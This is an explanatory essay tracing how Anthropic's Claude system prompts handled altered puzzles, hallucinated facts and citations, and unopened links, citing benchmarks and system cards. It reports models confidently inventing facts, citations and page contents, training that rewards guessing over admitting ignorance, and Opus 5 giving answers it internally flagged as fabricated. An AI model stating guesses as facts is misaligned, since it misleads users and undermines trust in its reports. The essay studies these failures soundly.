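The Sonnet 3.5 prompts of July and September 2024 had no instruction about puzzles. Anthropic added one on October 22, 2024, along with the counting instruction, and kept the wording in November. It told Claude that when a user showed it a "familiar puzzle", it should write out the constraints stated in the message and quote the message "to support the existence of each constraint". Anthropic explained in the next sentence that Claude sometimes overlooked minor changes to well-known puzzles.

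In the Sonnet 3.7 prompt of February 24, 2025, Anthropic replaced this with a stricter procedure. When given a "classic puzzle", Claude first had to quote "every constraint or premise" word for word to check that the puzzle was not a new variant. Anthropic no longer mentioned that Claude made such mistakes.

The two wordings guard against somewhat different errors. The October version let Claude state a constraint in its own words if it could support it with a quotation from the message. That would catch a constraint Claude had supplied from memory, because if it wrote that the doors were closed, it would find nothing to quote. But Claude could still leave out the transparent doors, especially since a description of the doors is hardly a constraint. The February version fixed this by requiring Claude to include every premise as well.

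The February version also required the quotations to come before the answer. The October version didn't specify this order, but the same prompt had a general instruction to reason step by step, which covered logic problems. Anthropic dropped that instruction in February, so the puzzle instruction had to specify the order itself.

The February sentence has a stray "before" in the phrase "word for word before inside quotation marks", which Anthropic kept in the second Haiku 3.5 prompt.

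Anthropic dropped the puzzle instruction and several other patches in the first Sonnet 4 prompt, dated May 22, 2025. That prompt has a more general line, absent from Sonnet 3.7's, telling Claude that a user's message might contain "a false statement or presupposition" and that it should check this if uncertain. The line could help with an altered puzzle that has no solution, since asking for the solution presupposes that one exists. It is less likely to help when Claude is confident that it recognizes a famous problem, because the line tells it to check only if uncertain.

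### Why copying the conditions might help

Anthropic has not explained why it chose to have Claude quote the puzzle, but the way language models write suggests a reason. A mechanism called attention gives some parts of the preceding text more weight than others. In a near-copy of a famous puzzle, almost every word fits the famous solution, and only one or two suggest a different one. When the model quotes the puzzle, it has to write "transparent" where it would write "closed" from memory, so the changed word appears a second time, shortly before the answer.

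Quoting the puzzle can still fail. A model that knows the original very well may write down the version it remembers instead of the one in the message. It may also copy the changed word correctly and then ignore it. Anthropic's instruction covered only the left-hand column of the Monty Hall table, and all the reasoning is in the right-hand column.

The instruction also depended on Claude recognizing a puzzle as familiar or classic. A homework question with a changed condition can produce the same error without looking like a puzzle. Quoting the user's message also doesn't help if the user never stated the condition that matters.

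### Recitation in the models that had the patch

Researchers had been altering known problems for some time before Anthropic dropped the instruction. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, varied the names and numbers in grade-school math problems, and the Misguided Attention collection contained altered riddles and thought experiments.

A larger test of altered puzzles appeared in April 2025, while the patch was still in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt. For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 17 annotators collect simple problems from the internet, mostly brain-teasers and reasoning puzzles for children. The annotators then changed each problem in as few words as possible so that it needed a completely different solution. Changing only the numbers didn't count, because models perform well on those variants. Each altered problem also had to have only one reasonable answer. The test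 has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images, all in Chinese.

In one pair of puzzles, two cars start 300 km apart and travel at 60 and 70 km/h. In the original, they drive toward each other and the question is when they will meet. The gap closes at 130 km/h, so they meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours and 18 minutes. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got the altered version wrong in an English translation as well. That failure is weaker evidence, because the translation has the cars travel "in the opposite directions", which could also describe cars approaching each other.

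The table gives percentage scores on the text problems. Each model tried every problem five times, and GPT-4o marked the answers. For the last two columns, the researchers added a sentence telling the model that the problems contained no mistakes and that it should follow their literal meaning.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original, told to read literally | Altered, told to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
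| Sonnet 3.5 | 69.8 | 22.3 | 69.5 | 29.5 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 77.3 | 26.8 | 72.4 | 35.4 |
| Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking | 80.0 | 25.1 | 79.2 | 29.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |

Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 52 points from the original problems to the altered ones. No model did better than o1 on the altered problems without help. Extended thinking raised Sonnet 3.7's score on the originals by almost three points but did not raise its score on the altered ones. Longer reasoning had largely replaced the general instruction to think step by step, but it could not replace the puzzle patch, because a model can start from the wrong puzzle and reason about it at length.

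The models did worst on 32 text problems that had no solution, such as one asking which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows. Sonnet 3.7 got 10.6% of these right, and no model reached 15%.

Yan and colleagues tested a method close to the stated purpose of Anthropic's instruction, which was to check for a new variant, but they didn't test the instruction itself. They gave each model the original problem and its solution before asking the altered one, so it could compare the two directly. Sonnet 3.7's score rose by less than three points, to 29.5%. Adding the instruction to read literally raised it to 38.5%. Showing the model five other altered problems with their solutions worked about as well, at 38.1%. Anthropic's patch asked Claude to make a similar comparison with an original it had only in memory, so the patch probably reduced the fault but fell far short of removing it.

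### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

An altered puzzle can look like a mistake. In school problems, cars that start in different cities usually meet, and someone who asks how long that will take presumably expects them to meet. A user who writes that the cars drive apart may have copied the question wrongly, in which case the standard answer is the useful one. People often correct each other's slips this way, and a chat assistant that took every slip literally would be tiresome.

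The instruction to read literally tested this objection. If the models had noticed the change and silently corrected it, a guarantee that the problems contained no mistakes should have removed most of the gap. But the average drop only shrank from 52 points to 47. Some models may have distrusted the guarantee, but that is unlikely to explain a remaining drop this large. A model that suspects a mistake can also say so and answer both versions, using one extra sentence.

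The objection is right that making a model more suspicious has a downside. With the literal instruction, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems dropped from 81.9% to 44.4%. Some models became pedantic. When a problem asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of fairness and refused to give a definite answer.

The instruction lowered Sonnet 3.7's score by 4.9 points on the original puzzles and raised it by 8.6 on the altered versions, so it would improve the overall score only if more than about 36% of the puzzles were altered. Few users of a chat app are likely to alter their puzzles that often. For Sonnet 3.5, which lost only 0.3 points and gained 7.2, the threshold is about 3.5%. Anthropic's patch had different wording and may have lowered scores on the originals less, since it asked Claude to quote the message rather than distrust its ordinary reading. But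 the comparison shows that an instruction that does little harm to one model's performance can do more harm than good in its successor.

### Results on later Claude models

Breunig concluded that post-training had replaced the patches missing from Claude 4's system prompt. If that is right, it applies to the puzzle instruction too. But Breunig's only example of a trick question that no longer fooled the model was counting the r's in "strawberry", and getting better at counting letters doesn't show that a model has stopped reciting puzzle solutions.

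A test from June 2026 suggests the opposite. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so no trick is needed. A model that still answers with a horse called Friday is applying the remembered solution to a question that doesn't need it.

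The researchers gave all 60 riddles to nine models, ten times each. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers for four of the models, along with the results for 100 adults who each answered six riddles on paper.

| | Classic riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 |
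| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Opus 4.6 scored highest of the nine models on the classic riddles and lowest on the altered ones. It did much worse on the altered ones than Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older Claude model. The marking was lenient, since inventive answers to the altered riddles counted as correct if they made logical sense.

Memorization seems to explain much of this. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of every classic riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Opus 4.6 reproduced the rest almost exactly for 43% of the riddles, and Haiku 4.5 for 10%. Across the nine models, the better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Such strong memorization could also interfere with the old patch, because a model might recite the original when it is supposed to quote the user.

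But a model can memorize classic riddles and still answer altered versions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed just as many riddles almost word for word as Opus 4.6, yet it solved 91% of the altered ones.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The researchers discarded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, which affected only 8 of 600 trials, so almost none of the participants had a remembered solution to repeat. People who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might do worse on the altered version.

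Fascendini and colleagues also anticipated a broader version of the typing-error objection. Riddles on the internet nearly always have a trick, so it may be sensible for a model to look for one whenever a question is worded like a riddle. Many of the altered items also kept the closing question "How is that possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining. The researchers replied that even if the habit is sensible, the models still failed to check whether each question needed a trick.

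These scores probably exaggerate how often Claude makes such mistakes in Anthropic's apps. The researchers asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and no model used extended thinking, so Opus 4.6 had almost no room to work through the conditions. Still, when it had to answer quickly, it recited far more often than it reasoned. Anthropic released the model nine months after dropping the puzzle instruction, so training had not removed the tendency by then and had, at best, taught the model to overcome it when there was room to think.

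### Newer trick questions

In early 2026, a question about a car wash became a popular trick question for language models, though it was not based on any classic puzzle. A user wants to get a car washed, lives 50 meters from the car wash, and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking because the distance was so short, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

The error resembles recitation, since the model follows a familiar pattern (short distances are for walking) and overlooks a condition that overrides it. But the February 2025 patch would not have helped. The question isn't a classic puzzle, and quoting every premise would not reveal that the car must come too, because the user never says so.

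In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions of this kind. One type involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each question surrounds the impossible step with numbers that a model might start calculating with. A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and declined to produce a plan.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, passing on 54.8% of the questions, while Opus 4.6 passed on 44.5%. Opus 4.7 noticed nothing wrong on 31.1% of the questions, and on another 13.5% it recognized the problem but went along with the request anyway. Quotation can only make Claude notice a changed condition, and this last group suggests that noticing would not always have changed its answer.

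Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote their questions and kept versions that a strong model had answered incorrectly, so the scores don't estimate how often Claude fails in ordinary use. They also found that the models often gave the relevant fact correctly when asked about it without the distracting task, and that prompting alone could recover much of the lost accuracy.

Other experiments on the car wash question suggest that such a remedy is fragile. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tested several prompts on one model. Without help, the model never gave the right answer. When the prompt told it to use the STAR method, a job interview format that covers situation, task, action and result in that order, it was right 85% of the time. The format probably helps because the model must write that the task is to wash the car before it chooses how to get there.

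A month later, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reported that the same remedy had stopped working in InterviewMate, software for job interviews. The program had once answered correctly, but after its developer added many other instructions to the system prompt, several of which favored giving the answer first, it recommended walking even though the STAR instruction was still there. The evidence comes from one question and one program, but Claude's prompt had a similar tension in February 2025, when Anthropic told Claude both to quote every premise of a classic puzzle and to give the shortest answer it could.

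Opus 4.7's ten-point lead over Opus 4.6 suggests that the weakness is shrinking. Neither of the 2026 benchmarks covers Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, which always think before they answer and so can check a puzzle's conditions first. Yan and colleagues found that extended thinking didn't help with altered problems, but they tested models from early 2025, and reasoning models have improved a lot since then.

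### A later rule against quoting users

If Anthropic brought back the puzzle instruction, it would now have to reconcile it with a style rule. In the Opus 5 prompt of October 30, 2026, Anthropic told Claude generally not to quote or paraphrase parts of a user's messages unless asked, because doing so "can come across as rude". The rule was not in the July 24 version of the prompt, and it was still in the November 9 version.

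The new rule came 17 months after the puzzle instruction disappeared, so it can't have been the reason for the removal. It does show a drawback of the old patch that accuracy tests don't measure. If someone typed in a riddle for fun, Claude would have repeated it to them clause by clause before answering.

The conflict is only partial, because the word "generally" allows exceptions to the rule. Anthropic could write an exception for puzzles. A model that thinks before it replies could also copy out the conditions in its thinking, since the rule applies to what Claude writes when responding to the user.

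## Warnings about invented facts and citations

Users can catch a miscounted letter or a misread riddle by rereading their own message. They are much less likely to catch an invented fact, because they usually ask about things they don't know. Language models state invented facts and cite nonexistent books and papers in the same tone they use for true statements. Researchers call both kinds of error hallucinations.

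Anthropic responded in its 2024 prompts by telling Claude to give users two warnings, one about obscure facts and one about citations. It left both out of the first Sonnet 4 prompt in May 2025, although its tests later showed that Claude still hallucinated. Since February 2026, a different instruction, on admitting uncertainty, has partly served the same purpose.

### The warning about obscure facts

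The earliest published version is in the Opus 3 prompt of July 12, 2024. If a reply contained "a lot of precise information" about a very obscure person, object or topic, Anthropic told Claude to end it with a short reminder that it might hallucinate. The instruction covered information unlikely to appear more than once or twice on the internet. Claude was to leave the reminder out if the information appeared online many times, even if the subject was fairly obscure.

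In the Sonnet 3.5 prompt of the same date, the reminder depended on the question instead of the reply. Suppose a user asks about an 18th-century village organ builder, and Claude answers with general remarks about how organ builders worked then. The Opus 3 wording didn't require a reminder, because the reply contained little that Claude could have invented, but the Sonnet 3.5 wording did, because the subject was obscure. The Sonnet 3.5 rule was easier to follow, since Claude didn't have to assess its own reply, but it also made Claude add warnings to sound answers.

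Anthropic kept the Sonnet 3.5 wording through November 2024, then widened the reminder in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt of February 2025 to also cover very recent events, releases and research. As with obscure facts, little has been written about something that happened just before a model's training ended, because people have had little time to write about it. The prompt also instructed Claude to warn users about obscure or specific AI topics, including Anthropic's own part in AI advances.

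Anthropic also told Sonnet 3.7 to recommend that users double-check, without directing them to a particular website or source. Anthropic didn't explain why, but one likely reason is that a model that may invent a fact may also invent a source for checking it.

### The warning about citations

The Opus 3 prompt had no separate instruction about citations. In the Sonnet 3.5 prompts, Anthropic told Claude to give a warning whenever it mentioned or cited particular articles, papers or books. Claude was to say that it had no access to search or a database and "may hallucinate citations", so users should check them. Read literally, the instruction applied even when Claude mentioned a well-known book such as *Pride and Prejudice*.

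For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic replaced the warning with a restriction. If a user asked about papers, books or articles on a niche topic, Claude was to explain what it knew about the topic without naming particular works, and to tell the user that it couldn't share information about such works without search or a database. The table shows how the rules differed in practice.

| Situation | Opus 3 | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 3.7 |
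|---|---|---|---|
| Claude discusses the organ builder in general terms | No warning | Warning | Warning |
| Claude gives the builder's dates and lists the organs | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| Claude describes a popular phone released just before its training ended | No warning | No warning | Warning |
| Claude mentions *Pride and Prejudice* | No warning | Citation warning | No warning |
| The user asks for papers on the organ builder | Names papers, with a general warning | Names papers, with both warnings | Names no papers |

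The two Haiku 3.5 prompts again differ. The text-only prompt contains both Sonnet 3.5 warnings. The other, like Sonnet 3.7's, has the restriction on naming works, but it lacks the sentence about AI topics.

The text-only Haiku prompt also limits caveats to one sentence per reply. A request for papers on an obscure subject called for both warnings, so Claude had to fit them into one sentence or disobey an instruction. Anthropic was evidently already worried about too many caveats while it still required these two.

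### What a warning leaves unchanged

A warning at the end of a reply can't correct an invented date or title, because the model has already written it. An instruction that mentions hallucination might still make Claude a little more careful from the start, but Anthropic didn't ask for more care in these lines, and the archive contains no test of such an effect.

Suppose Claude, without either instruction, would name ten papers on a niche topic, seven real and three invented. Under the Sonnet 3.5 instruction, the user gets all ten and has to find the three that don't exist. The user gets none under the Sonnet 3.7 instruction, which removes the seven real papers along with the three invented ones. A more accurate model would name only the seven real papers, but neither instruction gave Claude a way to tell which ones were real.

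Telling a model to answer only if it knows doesn't always work either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The same researchers asked several chat assistants how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", again telling them to answer only if they knew, and to give only the number. The answer is one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Meta AI and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did about as badly, and some answers were as high as 6 and 7. The researchers tested Sonnet 3.7 on claude.ai in May 2025, when its system prompt still told it to number the letters before answering. Their request for only a number left no room for that step, and the patch didn't prevent the error.

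### Why training leaves models guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucination to both stages of training. They prove that the first stage, when a model learns to predict text, would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their argument compares writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and the other half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. A language model can take this test without further training. If it gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, its answer counts as "true", and otherwise as "false". The threshold is 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. The result links the model's score on this test to the errors it makes when it writes:

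share of false output ≥ 2 × share misclassified − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, here the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and how often they occur. The researchers argue that δ is small after the first stage of training.

The factor of 2 is easiest to see for falsehoods that the model mistakes for truths. The E falsehoods together make up half the test, so each one makes up 1/(2E) of it. The model mistakes a falsehood for a truth only if it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/E, so the falsehood's share of what the model writes is more than twice its share of the test.

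For birthdays, V/E in the formula is about 0.003, because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. If the model misclassifies 10% of the birthday statements in the test, at least 19.7% of the birthdays it writes will be false, minus the small term δ. For people whose birthdays never appeared in its training text, the model can't do much better than chance on the test, so nearly every birthday it writes for them will be wrong.

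The 2025 paper extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala, which implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model after only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A fact that appears only once could easily have been absent, so when many facts of one kind appear once, many others of that kind are probably missing. Anthropic defines obscure information as the kind found no more than once or twice on the internet, which is close to the category in which the theory predicts errors.

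A model could still avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to learn this in post-training because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing therefore can't lower the score. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. A model that admits it doesn't know the other 40 scores 60, while one that guesses at all of them and gets 4 right scores 64.

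| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 64 |
| False answers | 0 | 36 |
| Score when only correct answers count | 60 | 64 |
| Score when each false answer costs a point | 60 | 28 |

The usual scoring ranks the guessing model first, even though more than a third of its answers are false. If a model loses a point for each false answer, a guess raises its score on average only when the guess is more likely than not to be right. The researchers want developers to penalize false answers in the main benchmarks, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

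Human preferences can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on those ratings can score higher for inventing something plausible than for saying "I don't know".

Some theorists are more pessimistic. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a scale for users to rate how reliable a model seems, cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can answer every possible question correctly. That limits what a model can get right, but it doesn't have to make the model guess. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it wouldn't be useful.

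Models also have some information about what they don't know. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. So models hallucinate partly because they don't act on uncertainty they could have detected.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found one way Claude can come to invent facts. Claude declined to answer by default, but a feature (a pattern of activity inside the model) that responds to familiar names could suppress that default. This is useful when Claude has learned a lot about the person. But when Claude recognizes the name and hasn't learned the fact the user wants, it writes something plausible instead of declining.

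### Why citations are easy to invent

A request for a citation often creates this situation. A researcher's name may appear in thousands of documents, while the title of one of their lesser-known papers appears in only a few. The model may have learned enough about the field and the researcher's work to produce a convincing title without having learned the real one.

Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web.

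| Model | Title given | University and year given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |

All three titles and years were wrong; Kalai finished the dissertation in 2001. But each title sounds plausible for a computer science dissertation, and a reader who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to doubt it.

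Citations are easier to invent because they follow strict conventions, with an author, a title, a year and a publisher or journal. Training data contains an enormous number of them, so a model can learn the pattern very well without learning most of the individual entries. A precise year or a university also makes a reference look checked.

Citations also have to be nearly exact. A model can explain an idea correctly in its own words, but if it paraphrases a title, the reader may go looking for a paper that doesn't exist. A blind guess at a title is also much less likely to be right than one at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance, because the number of plausible titles is practically unlimited.

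The researchers tested the three models in May 2025, shortly before Anthropic dropped its warnings. They used the dissertation only as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models invent references.

### How often later Claude models guess

Anthropic tests new models on obscure questions without web search. Its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, a report on tests of the model, covers three sets of such questions: Anthropic's own 100Q-Hard; SimpleQA Verified, which is based on a test by OpenAI; and AA-Omniscience, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Other Claude models marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure.

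With extended thinking, Opus 4.5 gave more correct answers than earlier Claude models on 100Q-Hard, AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, with a gain of 11 percentage points on the last. But it gave about as many wrong answers as its predecessors on 100Q-Hard and AA-Omniscience, and more on SimpleQA Verified. On SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, the model also said it was unsure less often with thinking on. Anthropic concluded that it was "still far from removing factual hallucinations" when the model had no outside tools.

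The same document describes better results on questions with false premises. Anthropic asked about invented concepts, such as the "Martinez-Singh hypothesis of atoll succession", or credited a real scholar with an invented theory. It wrote two versions of each question, one asking directly whether the concept existed and the other assuming that it did. Anthropic counted Claude as dishonest if it rejected the concept in the first version but went along with it in the second. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of this dishonesty of any Claude model tested, with almost no room left for improvement.

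This test measures only consistency. If Claude believed in the invented theory both times, Anthropic didn't count the answers as dishonest, even though a user who asked about the theory would have received a false account of it.

AA-Omniscience gives the best view of how often models guess. Artificial Analysis designed the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, to reward a model for declining to answer when it is uncertain. The test's main statistic, the "hallucination rate", is easy to misread because it excludes the questions a model gets right. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining.

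Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. A rate of 50% then means that it answered 150 of the other 300 wrongly and declined the remaining 150, so fewer than half of its answers were false. The table compares this model with a weaker but more cautious one.

| | Strong model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 250 |
| Wrong | 150 | 150 |
| Declined | 150 | 600 |
| Hallucination rate | 150 ÷ 300 = 50% | 150 ÷ 750 = 20% |
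| Wrong answers out of all questions | 15% | 15% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that two models with very different hallucination rates can give users false answers equally often. The rate is useful for judging how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but calculating how many false answers users would receive also requires the model's accuracy.

On a recent version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, so it answered at most 21% of the questions wrongly, even if it never declined to answer. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a very small model, was third at 8%. A model can have a low hallucination rate without much knowledge if it declines often enough.

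Claude models did well on this test in late 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Opus 4.1 first on its overall index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and attributed its lead to a low hallucination rate. The scores of competing models from OpenAI and xAI depended more on answering more questions correctly. But even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

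*Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by karozieminski, reports that in the spring of 2026 Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% on AA-Omniscience, compared with 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and recommends Opus 4.7 over GPT-5.5 for work with citations. That is a reasonable guess, since a model that admits ignorance about facts may also do so about papers, but the benchmark doesn't require models to produce references.

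Artificial Analysis now uses a revised version of the test, so older rates may not be comparable with newer ones. Anthropic's comparison of two neighboring models is a better guide to how Claude has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that, on the public part of AA-Omniscience, the model's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its hallucination rate was 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 answered 17 more questions in every hundred, which added 11 right answers and 6 wrong ones.

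A user who wants as many correct answers as possible would prefer Opus 5, though one who can't check any of them might prefer Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still scores higher if each wrong answer cancels out a right one. Its net score is then 0.49, on a scale where 1 means every answer was right and 0 means right and wrong answers were equally common.

Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic gave only to selected organizations, also guessed often when it didn't know the answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports that the model answered 60.1% of the 100Q-Hard questions correctly, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6, and said it was unsure on 12.9%. It answered the remaining 27% wrongly, which is about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

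Anthropic found signs that Opus 5 sometimes registers that it is inventing something. When the model produced invented facts, a method that translates its internal activity into short plain-language descriptions sometimes identified the material as a fabrication. Anthropic looked mostly at an early snapshot of the model and at conversations that its monitoring had already flagged as worrying, so this finding doesn't show how common this is. But it fits the evidence that models have information about their own uncertainty and don't always use it. The same document reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

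### Why Anthropic may have dropped the warnings

These results make it unlikely that Anthropic dropped the warnings because training had stopped Claude from hallucinating. Six months after the first Sonnet 4 prompt, Anthropic wrote that factual hallucinations were far from gone. Training may still have made the warnings less necessary, because a model that declines to answer an obscure question doesn't need to add that its answer may be wrong. Anthropic says it trains Claude to recognize the limits of its knowledge, and the good result for Opus 4.1 suggests that this training had some effect by August 2025.

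The arrival of web search explains more, especially for citations. In both versions of the citation instruction, Anthropic had Claude tell users it lacked access to search or a database. This became false in any chat where the user had turned search on. A model with search can also check whether a paper exists. In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 almost always read an unfamiliar program's documentation before running a command, rather than guessing.

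This explanation has two weaknesses. The warning about obscure facts didn't mention search, so nothing in it had become false. And according to Anthropic, the prompts it now publishes for current models are for chats with search turned off, where both warnings would still be accurate. In May 2025, though, the company may have used one core prompt whether search was on or off.

Anthropic may also have decided that blanket warnings helped users too little to justify including them in so many replies. Suppose that Claude gives users 100 citations, 20 of them invented. If it attaches the same warning to all of them, users have to check all 100 to find the 20. If it marks only the 30 it is least sure of, and these include 15 of the invented ones, users can find 15 of the 20 by checking 30 citations.

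| | Citations to check | Inventions found | Inventions among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same warning on all 100 | 100 | 20 | None left to check |
| Warning on the 30 least certain | 30 | 15 | 5 of 70, or about 7% |

Selective warnings would let users find three-quarters of the invented citations with less than a third of the checking. Users would miss the other five, and might trust those more because Claude hadn't marked them. But few people check 100 citations, and someone who sees the same warning under every reply has little reason to read it.

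The evidence on how people respond to such warnings is indirect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* finds that raters often prefer confident answers, which suggests that users would like replies less with a warning attached. It doesn't show whether the warning would still lead them to check more facts, which was its purpose. To settle this, researchers would have to give people the same replies with and without the warning and compare how many of the false statements they looked up.

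Anthropic's other instructions suggest that it came to prefer fewer caveats. After the one-sentence limit for Haiku 3.5, Anthropic told Sonnet 3.7 to give the shortest answer it could. In the Opus 5 prompt of November 2026, Anthropic still asks the model to keep disclaimers brief and devote most of the reply to the main answer.

The most plausible explanation is that Anthropic removed the warnings for all these reasons: search had made the citation instruction inaccurate in many chats, training had made Claude somewhat readier to admit ignorance, and a fixed warning was a clumsy way to deal with the remaining problem. Anthropic also removed the instructions on counting and puzzles in the same rewrite, so it may not have considered each instruction separately.

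### The later instruction on uncertainty

Between the Opus 4.5 prompt of January 18, 2026 and the Opus 4.6 prompt of February 5, Anthropic added an instruction with a similar purpose. It told Claude to say so if it was "not absolutely certain" that the information it was recalling was true and relevant, and to tell the user that they could turn on web search. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 received the same instruction.

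For the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic shortened the warning and removed the word "absolutely". If Claude isn't certain that something it recalls is "true and on-point", it should say so and suggest turning on web search for newer information. Taken literally, the earlier wording would have required a caveat on almost everything, since a model can rarely be absolutely certain.

Anthropic used to have Claude warn users whenever they asked certain kinds of questions. The new instruction has Claude warn them when it doubts a particular recollection. Suppose a user with search turned off asks Opus 5 for papers on the village organ builder. Opus 5 may name, without comment, a paper it remembers well, say it is unsure of another, and suggest a search. Sonnet 3.7 would have withheld both titles, and Sonnet 3.5 would have given both with the same warning.

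This is closer to the selective marking in the example with 100 citations, and it gives users something more practical to do than double-check. But it works only if Claude notices its doubt and reports it, and Anthropic found that Opus 5 fell short at this. Claude had to give the old warning whenever it recognized that a topic was obscure, even if it felt no doubt about its answer.

Anthropic may also have intended the instruction more narrowly, for facts that have gone out of date rather than papers that never existed. It put the instruction in the part of the prompt about the knowledge cutoff, the date after which Claude's training gives it no reliable knowledge, and the Opus 5 wording recommends search for "newer information". The instruction doesn't mention citations, so a user who asks for references with search turned off now depends on Claude to apply a general rule about uncertainty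 to those references.

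## Links, videos and missing files

Language models also invent the contents of things they never received. A user may paste a link and ask for a summary, or ask about a photo without attaching it, and the model may describe the page or the photo anyway. In several of its 2024 prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it couldn't open links. Anthropic removed that statement in February 2025, a few weeks before Claude could search the web. As Claude gained tools, it could also make the opposite mistake and deny an ability it had, so Anthropic added an instruction against that in April 2026. Anthropic has included a separate reminder about missing attachments since November 2025.

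### Guessing a page from its address

When a user puts a link in a message, the model receives only the text of the address. A separate tool has to fetch the page, and in 2024 Claude had no such tool in the apps. But an address often includes a few words from the headline, the name of the site and a date, which can be enough for the model to write a convincing summary without having read the page.

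Suppose a user asks for a summary of a newspaper article whose address contains "2024/03" and ends in "riverside-library-closure-vote". A model that can't open the article might give the answers in the second column.

| | Model's summary | Actual article | Basis of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Closing the Riverside library | Closing the Riverside library | The address |
| Date | March 2024 | March 2024 | The address |
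| Result | 5 to 4 in favor of closing | Unanimous vote to keep it open | A guess |
| Reason | Budget cuts | A local firm offered to pay for repairs | A common reason for closing libraries |

The model gets the subject and the date right, which makes the invented result more believable. Anyone who had read the article would notice the error, but people usually ask for summaries of articles they haven't read. Invented citations go unnoticed for a similar reason.

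A video's address often ends in a random string that reveals nothing about the contents, so the model has to rely on the user's words. If the user asks for "her three main arguments in this talk", the model can infer that the speaker is a woman who makes three arguments, and it may invent three plausible ones.

### The statement in the 2024 prompts

Between March and July 2024, Anthropic added an instruction to the Opus 3 prompt telling Claude that it "cannot open URLs, links, or videos". If a user seemed to expect Claude to do so, it was to clarify the situation and ask them to paste the relevant text or image into the conversation. Anthropic included this instruction, with almost the same wording, in all four published versions of the Sonnet 3.5 prompt, from July to November 2024, and in the text-only prompt for Haiku 3.5.

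This remedy worked better than the warnings about hallucination, which left the invented material in the reply. A user who pastes the library article gets an accurate summary after sending one extra message. The remedy works less well for videos, because the user can paste a transcript only if one exists.

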